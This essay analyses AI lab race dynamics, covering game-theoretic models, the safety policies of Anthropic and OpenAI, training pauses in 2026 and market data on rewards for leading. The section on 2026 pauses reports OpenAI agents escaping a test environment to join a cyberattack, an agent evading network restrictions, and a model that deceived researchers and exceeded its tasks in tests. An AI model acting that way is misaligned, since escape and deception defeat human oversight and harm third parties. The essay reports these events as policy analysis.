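A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can now build a lead until its rival finds out. The rival will then race too, but with both firms at full speed it cannot catch up. If the hazard is in the middle region and never rises above that region's upper boundary, pacing therefore holds only while the detection lag is shorter than a critical length. With higher hazards, pacing can hold at any lag, but joint racing is always a stable outcome too. A firm level with a racing rival cannot remove the danger by slowing down alone, because the rival keeps advancing the frontier.

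In the example's first row, with a hazard of 6% a year and a discount rate of 12%, their formula gives a critical lag of about 17 months. Adding the rank prize described above cuts the lag to about eight months. So competition for rank weakens restraint more when progress is hidden.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal research. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to a rival's move.

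The assumption that unreleased AI systems are harmless looks wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing escaped and attacked another company. If hidden work is dangerous, labs have less reason to race ahead in secret than the model implies.

### A trust problem or a prisoner's dilemma

Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the term in reporting on Pacing the Frontier, a petition by AI company employees for an international framework to slow development. In a trust problem, by contrast, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

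The same invented example can produce either game. Two labs share an industry worth $100 billion. Barring a catastrophe, each gets half if both pace or both race. If only one races, it gets 80% and its rival gets 20%. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is the same whether one lab races or both do.

With a 20% chance of catastrophe, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma (expected values in billions of dollars, Lab A's first):

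| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| **Lab A races** | 64, 16 | 40, 40 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A earns 64 by racing and 50 by pacing. If Lab B races, Lab A earns 40 by racing and 16 by pacing. Lab B faces the same choice, so both labs race and earn 40 each.

With a 50% chance of catastrophe, they face a trust problem:

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
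|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| **Lab A races** | 40, 10 | 25, 25 |

Racing against a lab that paces now earns 40 instead of 50, so neither lab wants to break a mutual pause. But if one lab races, the other still does better by racing too, so two labs that distrust each other will both race.

Once the chance of catastrophe in the game passes 37.5%, a lab does best to hold back if it trusts its rivals to do the same. This threshold depends on how much of the prize a lab wins by racing alone. It rises to 50% if that lab takes everything and falls to about 17% if it takes only 60%.

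A lab needs less trust in its rival as the danger grows. With a 40% chance of catastrophe, it will pace only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will too. At 50% it needs to be 60% sure, and at 80% only 15% sure.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) applied this reasoning to a race between the United States and China for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They argued that such a race could lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home, so both states should prefer mutual restraint. Inspections would not have to be perfect, because each state needs only enough confidence that the other is complying. The argument is weaker for companies, because a lab doesn't face a military strike if it pulls ahead. The danger that restrains it must come mostly from the technology.

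Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also modelled two states, and found that a trust problem is only one of four possibilities. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause without needing any assurance. If they fear it too little, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In the remaining case, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. Better communication would not help there, because the weaker state would race even if it fully trusted the leader to pause. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is small but growing as more people come to see the danger.

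### If labs misjudge the danger, or race anyway

A lab responds to the danger it believes in. If the true hazard in the pacing example is 20% a year but both firms think it is 4%, they race. One firm's mistake can be enough to make both race, because in the middle region a firm that estimates the hazard correctly will still race if it expects its rival never to slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, makes the stronger claim that labs will race even when they clearly see the danger. Tan compares the choice with a nuclear standoff. A state that doesn't strike first survives if its enemy doesn't either, so striking first becomes less attractive the more destructive a war would be. Waiting doesn't protect a lab in the same way, because it would still be exposed to the danger if a rival launched an unsafe system.

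Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases where labs launch at an expected loss. For example, two labs can each launch an AI at a cost of $10 billion, with an 80% chance that it is safe, and the first to launch takes the whole market. Going first beats going second if the market is worth more than $12.5 billion. But if a catastrophe would cost each lab $100 billion, launching has a positive expected value only if the market is worth more than $37.5 billion. Between those figures, both labs rush to launch even though they expect to lose money. Raising the cost of a catastrophe to $1 trillion deters neither lab, and it extends the region to $262.5 billion.

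Shared danger can even speed the labs up. A lab that believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and its rival's only 70%, thinks going first lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, going first is worth an extra $100 billion to that lab, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If each lab thinks its own AI is the safer one, greater fear of a catastrophe gives both more reason to hurry.

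These results depend on the assumption that a rival will launch regardless of what the lab does. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide whether to cooperate before a race begins, produces stable restraint when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. But Tan argues that once a race is under way, each side has to treat the other's acceleration as given. If a pause by one lab instead makes its rival more likely to pause, then pausing lowers the chance of catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan therefore disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly about whether labs respond to each other's restraint.

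### When trailing labs give up

A race can also slow down because some contestants stop trying, which economists call the discouragement effect. In Tullock's contest for a $10 billion prize, two equal labs spend $2.5 billion each. If one lab gets three times as much from each dollar, both spend about $1.9 billion. The weaker lab gains less from an extra dollar because it will probably lose anyway, and the stronger lab can spend less because its rival is no longer close.

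The best-known evidence comes from golf. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the economist Jennifer Brown compared players' scores in professional tournaments between 1999 and 2006 with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated for most of that period. Highly skilled golfers averaged almost one stroke more when Woods played. The scores of lower-ranked players, who had little chance of first prize, changed little or not at all. The effect disappeared during Woods's slump in 2003 and 2004, which suggests that his dominance had caused it. Tanaka and Ishino (2012) found a smaller effect of about 0.3 strokes for Masashi "Jumbo" Ozaki's rivals in Japan.

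Sprinting gives the opposite result. Hill (2014) found that 100-metre runners ran faster against Usain Bolt and were more likely to set a personal best. Hill attributed this to sprinters having no time in a ten-second race to react to a rival who is pulling away, whereas golfers can watch each other for days.

AI labs compete over years and can follow each other's releases, so they resemble the golfers in that respect. But competitors get discouraged only when they have little hope of catching the leader, so discouragement would do little to slow labs that are almost level. The effect also depends on rewards being set by rank. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm that is behind always races, because every improvement raises its profits even if it never takes the lead. A trailing lab may also gamble on a shortcut instead of giving up.

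### Pauses and a shelved release in 2026

Most of the recent examples of a lab holding back come from OpenAI. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and later that month paused training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the pause applied to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not answer questions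 about when the slowdown had begun.

OpenAI separately delayed a model called Astra, which it said had played no part in the attack. It had rated Astra a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy committed it to pausing development (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. The delay was short, and by early September OpenAI had begun to release the model as GPT-6 Astra (Fortune, 2026).

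On September 20, an OpenAI agent again got around its network restrictions, this time to send queries to a public chatbot. For the second time, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models, and Kahn reported that the company would not resume until it had confirmed a fix and run more tests.

Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had already launched three GPT-6 models that month, so it still had new products to sell.

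OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions. In Gan's main calibration, a lab that finishes a month late loses about 2.75% of what it can expect to own, so a two-week delay to all of its research would lose it about 1.4%. A lab that put speed above everything would not have accepted that loss. But the Astra delay lasted about a month and the first training pause two weeks, so both are much closer to repairs during a race than to the sustained pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe. The hold on the largest training run is the best candidate for real pacing, because OpenAI tied it to evidence of alignment rather than a date.

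OpenAI may also have had motives other than fear of a shared catastrophe. Its agents had attacked another company, which would give any firm legal and commercial reasons to fix its security. The shelved release is even weaker evidence that shared danger restrains the labs. Withholding a model from customers does not slow research unless the lab also stops building on it. If research continues, the lab's internal progress moves further ahead of what rivals can see, which makes it harder for them to trust that anyone is slowing down.

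Tan predicts that disasters short of extinction will not stop the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. OpenAI is a partial exception, since it slowed down after the July attack without an agreement that bound its rivals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). By contrast, Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them.

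## The case for competing to be first

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it thought a careful lab that fell behind would do little good. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. People who hold this view may agree that the race is dangerous, but they believe who leads it matters more than how fast the field moves. Others defend the speed itself because they expect slower progress to help a foreign rival or delay large benefits.

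### The race to the top

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), they reasoned that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful labs build it, so careful labs should be at the frontier. They thought labs there could hire the best safety researchers, gain credibility with policymakers and publish practices for rivals to copy. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026).

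Anthropic also hoped that its own ambition would motivate safety work. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied more capable models to stricter safeguards. The company argued that a lab has a competitive reason to pay for safety work if it has to solve a safety problem before it can train its next model.

Whether a careful lab makes the world safer by joining the race depends on its chance of winning, how well its precautions survive the pressure to hurry, and how it influences its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 40% without the careful lab. If it joins, everyone hurries a little more, and the chance becomes 45% if a rival wins but 20% if the careful lab does. Joining then reduces the overall risk if the careful lab has more than a one-in-five chance of winning. If competition weakens its precautions until its own risk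 is 35%, it needs a better than even chance. But if its example persuades rivals to reduce their risk to 38%, joining makes the world safer even if the careful lab never wins.

### Whether rivals followed

In December 2023, OpenAI published a safety framework broadly similar to Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted one since Anthropic did, and note that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. According to Anthropic, some rivals also introduced filters like its own to stop their models from helping with biological weapons.

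Anthropic published its safety policy first, but its rivals may have had other reasons to publish theirs. Dubach notes that labs under the same regulatory pressure could have developed similar policies independently. The UK government asked leading labs for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The idea didn't originate with Anthropic either. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic credited a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (now METR) were developing.

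The timing also weakens the claim that a careful lab has to be in first place. The clearest case of Anthropic influencing its rivals dates from 2023, when its revenue was about $100 million and OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best model. METR is a nonprofit that doesn't sell models at all. Being a serious competitor may have helped Anthropic get its rivals' attention, but it didn't have to be in the lead.

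Publishing a framework also takes little effort compared with following one. The safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its models would help people with basic training make weapons, are better evidence. Anthropic expected the security standard alone to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security and related tasks (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The company says the policy pushed it to develop these protections. If so, a public commitment led it to shift resources toward safety while it was competing hard.

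### Promises that depend on rivals

In Version 2.2, Anthropic promised publicly to put adequate safeguards in place before it trained or released any model that could cause a catastrophe. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stricter security, Anthropic would pause until the security was in place. But a footnote allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival pushed ahead without equivalent protection. The rival clauses changed as follows:

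| Version | Situation | What Anthropic wrote that it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | It might loosen its own restrictions |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | It might lower its safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
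| 3.0 (from February 2026) | Every rival with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | It will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its models if necessary |
| 3.0 (from February 2026) | Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | It will delay until it can make that case itself or loses its lead |

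Williams and Freund explain that the 2026 revision therefore reversed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals fell short. It now starts from a lower level and promises to go further only if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to try to match any better precaution that a rival introduces at a similar cost, but it did not promise to delay a model to do so.

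Anthropic's main reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), is that if a careful lab paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab would lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles Polborn's model, in which careful labs copy the most reckless one because catching up with it adds no danger. Anthropic had assumed something similar in the old footnote, where it justified lower safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This assumption would be wrong if each lab's models were dangerous on their own.

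Anthropic had other reasons for the revision besides competition. It had found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Some of the security it had planned for later models was also more than any company could provide alone, because protection against the most capable state hackers would probably need government help.

Williams and Freund think that admitting these limits was better than leaving in place a promise Anthropic probably would not have honored. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could force a pause. But a lab's example can lower its rivals' standards as well as raise them, and Williams and Freund worry that other labs will weaken their own commitments in response to the change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling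 Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

OpenAI reserved the right, in the April 2025 version of the company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

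The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, which Anthropic's old footnote did not, but that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If every lab had such a clause and followed it, none could be the first to lower its safeguards. But if a single lab without one lowered its safeguards, the others could follow, each staying slightly more careful than the lab below it. The clause shows that OpenAI expects competition to put its safeguards under pressure, but not that it would lower them.

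### What a careful leader would do with its lead

For the race to the top to work, a careful lab has to behave differently once it is ahead. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as long as necessary, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Similarly, when everyone's capability is public, the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues uses its lead to improve safety, up to the point where its rival would catch up. A lab that is two weeks ahead could therefore delay very little under such a promise compared with one that is two years ahead.

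It also covers only very advanced systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. This evidence is hard to get when labs use their best systems internally before releasing them.

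Anthropic has since held back without any of these conditions clearly applying. On November 30, 2026, it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Amodei, said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Since April 2026, the company's policy has stated that it might pause in cases its commitments about rivals do not cover. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the step as a pause in general releases. As with OpenAI's shelved model, this need not slow research. If either lab was setting an example of restraint in 2026, it was OpenAI, which had paused training months earlier.

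There is better evidence that Anthropic will give up business for a principle. In early 2026 it refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court to block the designation. But the dispute was about how a customer could use AI, and Anthropic could hold its position without falling behind in research.

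### Bengio's call to leave

Some safety researchers no longer believe they can do enough from inside a leading lab. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "playing with our lives" (BNN Bloomberg, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026). That week, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton explained leaving the company for METR: "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety".

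In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged employees who prioritize safety to leave the frontier labs. He acknowledged that staff there have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he wrote that safety efforts at the companies "are not sufficiently slowing a dangerous race" and sometimes conflict with the labs' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the belief, which he attributed to each American company, that it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally. The companies cannot all be right, and in Tan's model, a lab races harder when it thinks its own AI is the safest, so such beliefs can speed up every lab at once.

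Bengio offers his own nonprofit, LawZero, as an alternative. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, enough to cover Anthropic's recent computing and infrastructure bill for about two days. Only part of that bill pays for safety research, but the difference in resources shows why some researchers stay. The effect of leaving also depends on the lab. Losing the safety team slows down a lab that won't release a model without the team's approval. If the lab will release the model anyway, the remaining staff just know less about the dangers. Bengio's advice works best if managers already override their safety teams, while the race to the top requires managers to listen to those teams even when that means losing the lead.

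### The foreign rival

JD Vance, the US vice-president, told a summit in Paris in February 2025: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The usual argument for this position is that advanced AI will bring decisive military and economic power, that China will build it whatever the United States does, and that the world would be worse off if China built it first. Amodei shares some of this concern, and wrote in a January 2026 essay that Dubach quotes that autocracy "is simply not a form of government that people can accept" once AI is powerful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also argued for speed in *Situational Awareness* (2024), on the grounds that a healthy American lead would give the country time to make AI safe.

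A national lead does not require a contest among American labs. If the nearest Chinese lab were six months behind, the American labs could all slow down together, finish four months later than planned and still be first. Without an international agreement, Chinese progress limits how long they can pause, but which American lab is ahead doesn't matter to national security. Governments can also protect a lead by slowing the rival down. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

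If a country uses six months of its lead to work on safety, it loses those six months of military advantage. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore works only if the leader is willing to slow down and let its rival come closer.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for a national race on its own terms. They argue that racing would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers, and think that cooperation would secure most of the benefits with much less risk. Their doubt about dominance matters most here, because a modest advantage justifies much less danger than control of the world would. Katzke and Futerman warn that if first place did bring control of the world, a rival might go to war to prevent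 it.

The history of the atomic bomb supports their doubts about dominance. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but this monopoly led to neither lasting dominance nor an agreement on international control. The United States proposed such control in 1946, but as Bengio recalls, the plan had failed within a year.

The bomb project also shows how hard it is to stop once the rival is no longer a threat. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany was not close, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left on grounds of conscience. Advanced AI may give a more lasting advantage than the bomb did, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But anyone who defends racing as a way to gain time for safety work still has to explain why the leader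 would stop racing and use that time.

### The cost of delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." The claim is plausible if AI speeds up medical progress. About five million people die each month, so if AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, every month of delay would result in about half a million more deaths.

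A catastrophe that killed everyone would take about eight billion lives. On these figures, a month's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.006 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only about 0.06 points. At the racing pace in Gan's main calibration, a month's delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about two percentage points, more than thirty times the higher threshold. The size of that gain depends on uncertain assumptions, and the catastrophe in Gan's model need not kill everyone, but the estimates could be off by a wide margin and delay would still save more lives than it loses.

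The calculation also favors haste when another month would make AI little safer, however dangerous it is now. If safety research has stalled, people die during the delay and AI gets no safer, even when the remaining risk is high. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a related conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That requires a leader who is willing to stop when close to winning and is far enough ahead to do so without being overtaken.

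Amodei also worries about delayed benefits, but he sees much of the problem in drug approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he proposes faster approval for AI-assisted medicine. But for AI models, he wants mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe releases. If drug approval is the bottleneck, shortening it by a year would more than make up for a six-month delay in AI.

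### Research that benefits others

Economists have a more general reason to doubt that competing firms do too much research. Inventors rarely earn the full value of their inventions, because customers pay less than the inventions are worth to them and other firms learn from them. A company that considers only its own profit will therefore tend to do too little research.

A race also pushes firms toward doing too much research, since part of each firm's return comes from taking customers from rivals. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) measured both effects in US firms between 1981 and 2001. They used patents to identify firms working on similar technologies and sales to identify firms competing for the same customers. Research by firms with similar technologies made a firm more productive, while research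 by its competitors lowered its value. The first effect was much larger. They estimated that research returned 55% to society and 21% to the firm that paid for it, so firms did too little research even though some of it only took business from others.

These estimates do not include the risk of a catastrophe. If AI research had the same returns, the gap of 34 percentage points would disappear once each dollar of research caused 34 cents a year of expected harm that the lab did not count. If the harm were greater than that, labs would be doing too much research. Nobody has measured this harm, so someone who thinks the danger is small can reasonably conclude that labs should go faster.

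The benefits to others also depend on what the leader does with its discoveries. Discoveries spread when a lab publishes, sells access widely or loses staff to competitors, and spread much less when it keeps its best systems for its own researchers. Two of the arguments for speed therefore conflict, because when discoveries spread more easily, society gains more from faster research but a foreign rival also catches up sooner.

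Safety research also has spillovers, which may be larger. A method that prevents one lab's models from deceiving people can protect every lab's customers and the public, but the lab that paid for it gets only part of the benefit. Labs could therefore do too little research overall and still devote too large a share of it to capability.

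## How much more first place pays than second place

Competition gives labs a stronger incentive to spend on capability research when the leader earns much more than the lab behind it. People who think competition leaves safety underfunded often expect a small lead to decide which lab dominates the industry, while those who are less worried tend to expect several labs to share a growing market.

Gan varied the contest sensitivity in the three-lab model to see how much the gap in payoff between first and second place matters. Low sensitivity represents a market where arriving early helps, but customers can still switch to a later model.

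| Contest sensitivity | Chance of winning for a lab one year ahead of two level rivals | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 44% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Main calibration | 55% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Double | 75% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Doubling the sensitivity adds only six percentage points because research then takes 95% of computing power, the most the model allows.

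Lowering the share of the industry's value that depends on rank from a half to a quarter has the same effect as halving the sensitivity, while increasing it to three-quarters raises the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Two people who agree on everything else in the model could therefore differ by 26 percentage points on the chance of catastrophe if one thinks rank decides half as much of the industry's value as the other does. Even the lower of their estimates would be far above the 6% that Gan calculates for a common rule.

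A lab's pace cannot show how much of its incentive comes from the sensitivity and how much from the size of the prize. Measuring each one requires evidence about customers, investors and rivals.

### What customers pay the leader

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models from many labs. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily usage there around three model releases between January and April 2025. Developers adopted each new model quickly, and the initial jump in usage leveled off within a few weeks.

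Most of that usage did not come from rival labs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users away from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while usage of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both grew without visibly reducing usage of other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed popular even though it cost more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60% versus 73%).

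Why developers stayed is less clear. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* suggests that testing a new model may be expensive, that developers may have built their software around the old one, or that the models may suit different jobs. Any of these would make a lead on benchmarks worth less.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the OpenRouter data to December 2025. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage at some point that year. The leading lab usually had 25% to 50% of usage, and the second-place lab 15% to 30%. At the midpoints of those ranges, second place gets 60% as much usage as first, which is far from winner-take-all.

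The market for running AI models has also become less concentrated. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000, two equal firms score 5,000, and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that this market's score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years.

First place pays better within a single type of work than across the whole market. Demirer and colleagues found scores of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and almost 8,000 for translation. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter, and programmers chose more capable models on average than any other group. A lab that leads in programming therefore has more to lose than overall market shares suggest.

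Individual firms also tend to settle on one model. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, down from over 75% two years earlier. Most of the firms using several still had over 90% of their usage on one. Azure's closed models were mainly OpenAI's, so these figures are weak evidence about switching between labs. But they suggest that many firms try new models without moving much work to them.

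The usage data leave out ChatGPT and other consumer apps. They also come from a period of very fast growth, when daily usage on OpenRouter rose about fivefold between January and April 2025. In a market growing that fast, a lab can lose share and still sell more than before. If growth slows, one lab's gains will have to come from another, and the gap between what first and second place pay could widen.

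Revenue in 2026 is another reason to doubt that a higher overall rank brings a lab much more revenue from customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) puts it above $47 billion by May. OpenAI reported about $2 billion a month in March, or $24 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the companies may count sales through cloud providers differently.

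Throughout that growth, Anthropic did not have the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It took the lead in June 2026 for the first time since June 2024, according to the Pakistani news site ProPakistani. Epoch AI attributes much of the year's growth in demand to coding and to agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic seems to have earned its revenue by being very good at work customers would pay for, without being first overall.

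Other companies also earned a lot. On the podcast Excess Returns, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026 (*Full Transcript*). The spring run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $71 billion, or 65% of that. Their actual share was probably smaller, because both were growing and would have earned less over the full year than their spring run rates suggest.

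The larger drop comes further down the ranking. On OpenRouter, the labs ranked sixth to tenth together had 5% to 15% of usage, or 1% to 3% each on average. The second-place lab therefore had roughly ten times as much usage as a typical lab in that group. A lab that cares little about being first may still race hard to avoid falling out of the leading group.

A lab that falls behind can still rent out its data centers. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on computing power in 2025.

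### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were each the most used model for about a year. Demirer and colleagues found that the lead began to change more often around April 2024, and that by 2025 a model typically held it for only a few months.

The turnover in 2026 was just as fast. In June, Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Its lead was wider on FrontierMath's toughest problems, where it scored 88% to GPT-5.5's 75% or so, according to The Decoder. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on those problems and beat Anthropic's updated model on many other measures, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

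Anthropic regained the lead on November 9 with Claude Fable 5.2. In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch AI gave the model a record 174 points, five more than GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. In Gan's main calibration, a lab with that lead over two evenly matched rivals has a 41% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. But OpenAI closed the gap in eight days because its next model was almost ready, so the gap between released models can be much larger than the gap between the labs themselves.

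Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a leader can charge. The best of them are some months behind the frontier. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. But their share of usage on OpenRouter peaked at 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December, so cheaper open-weight models do not take all of a leader's customers.

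By a rough calculation, a short lead might be worth little compared with what a lab spends. Suppose that being first for two months raised Anthropic's sales by a fifth. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, the extra sales would come to $2.3 billion, less than 25% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure that quarter. Labs that spend this much must expect to gain something besides a two-month rise in sales, such as a place in the leading group or a much larger prize later.

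### What a leaderboard position is worth

Rank may matter more to investors, recruits and the press than to customers. A news article in Pakistan covered a one-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index and included a post about Anthropic "dethroning" its rival. Labs also advertise their rank. OpenAI introduced *GPT-6 Astra* on its launch page as the most intelligent and best aligned model in the world. The prediction market Polymarket has offered contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month, and has used a public leaderboard to settle them.

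Several labs can claim to be first at once, because the rankings disagree. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second on its index, while Epoch AI rated it roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. This makes the gap in prestige between first and second place smaller than it would be under a ranking with a single winner, but it also gives labs a reason to compete on whichever test they can win.

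Investors raised Anthropic's valuation from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, all before it took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general ranking of AI models. The valuation rose about fivefold over that period while the company's revenue run rate rose about ninefold, so revenue growth can explain the increase without any premium for rank.

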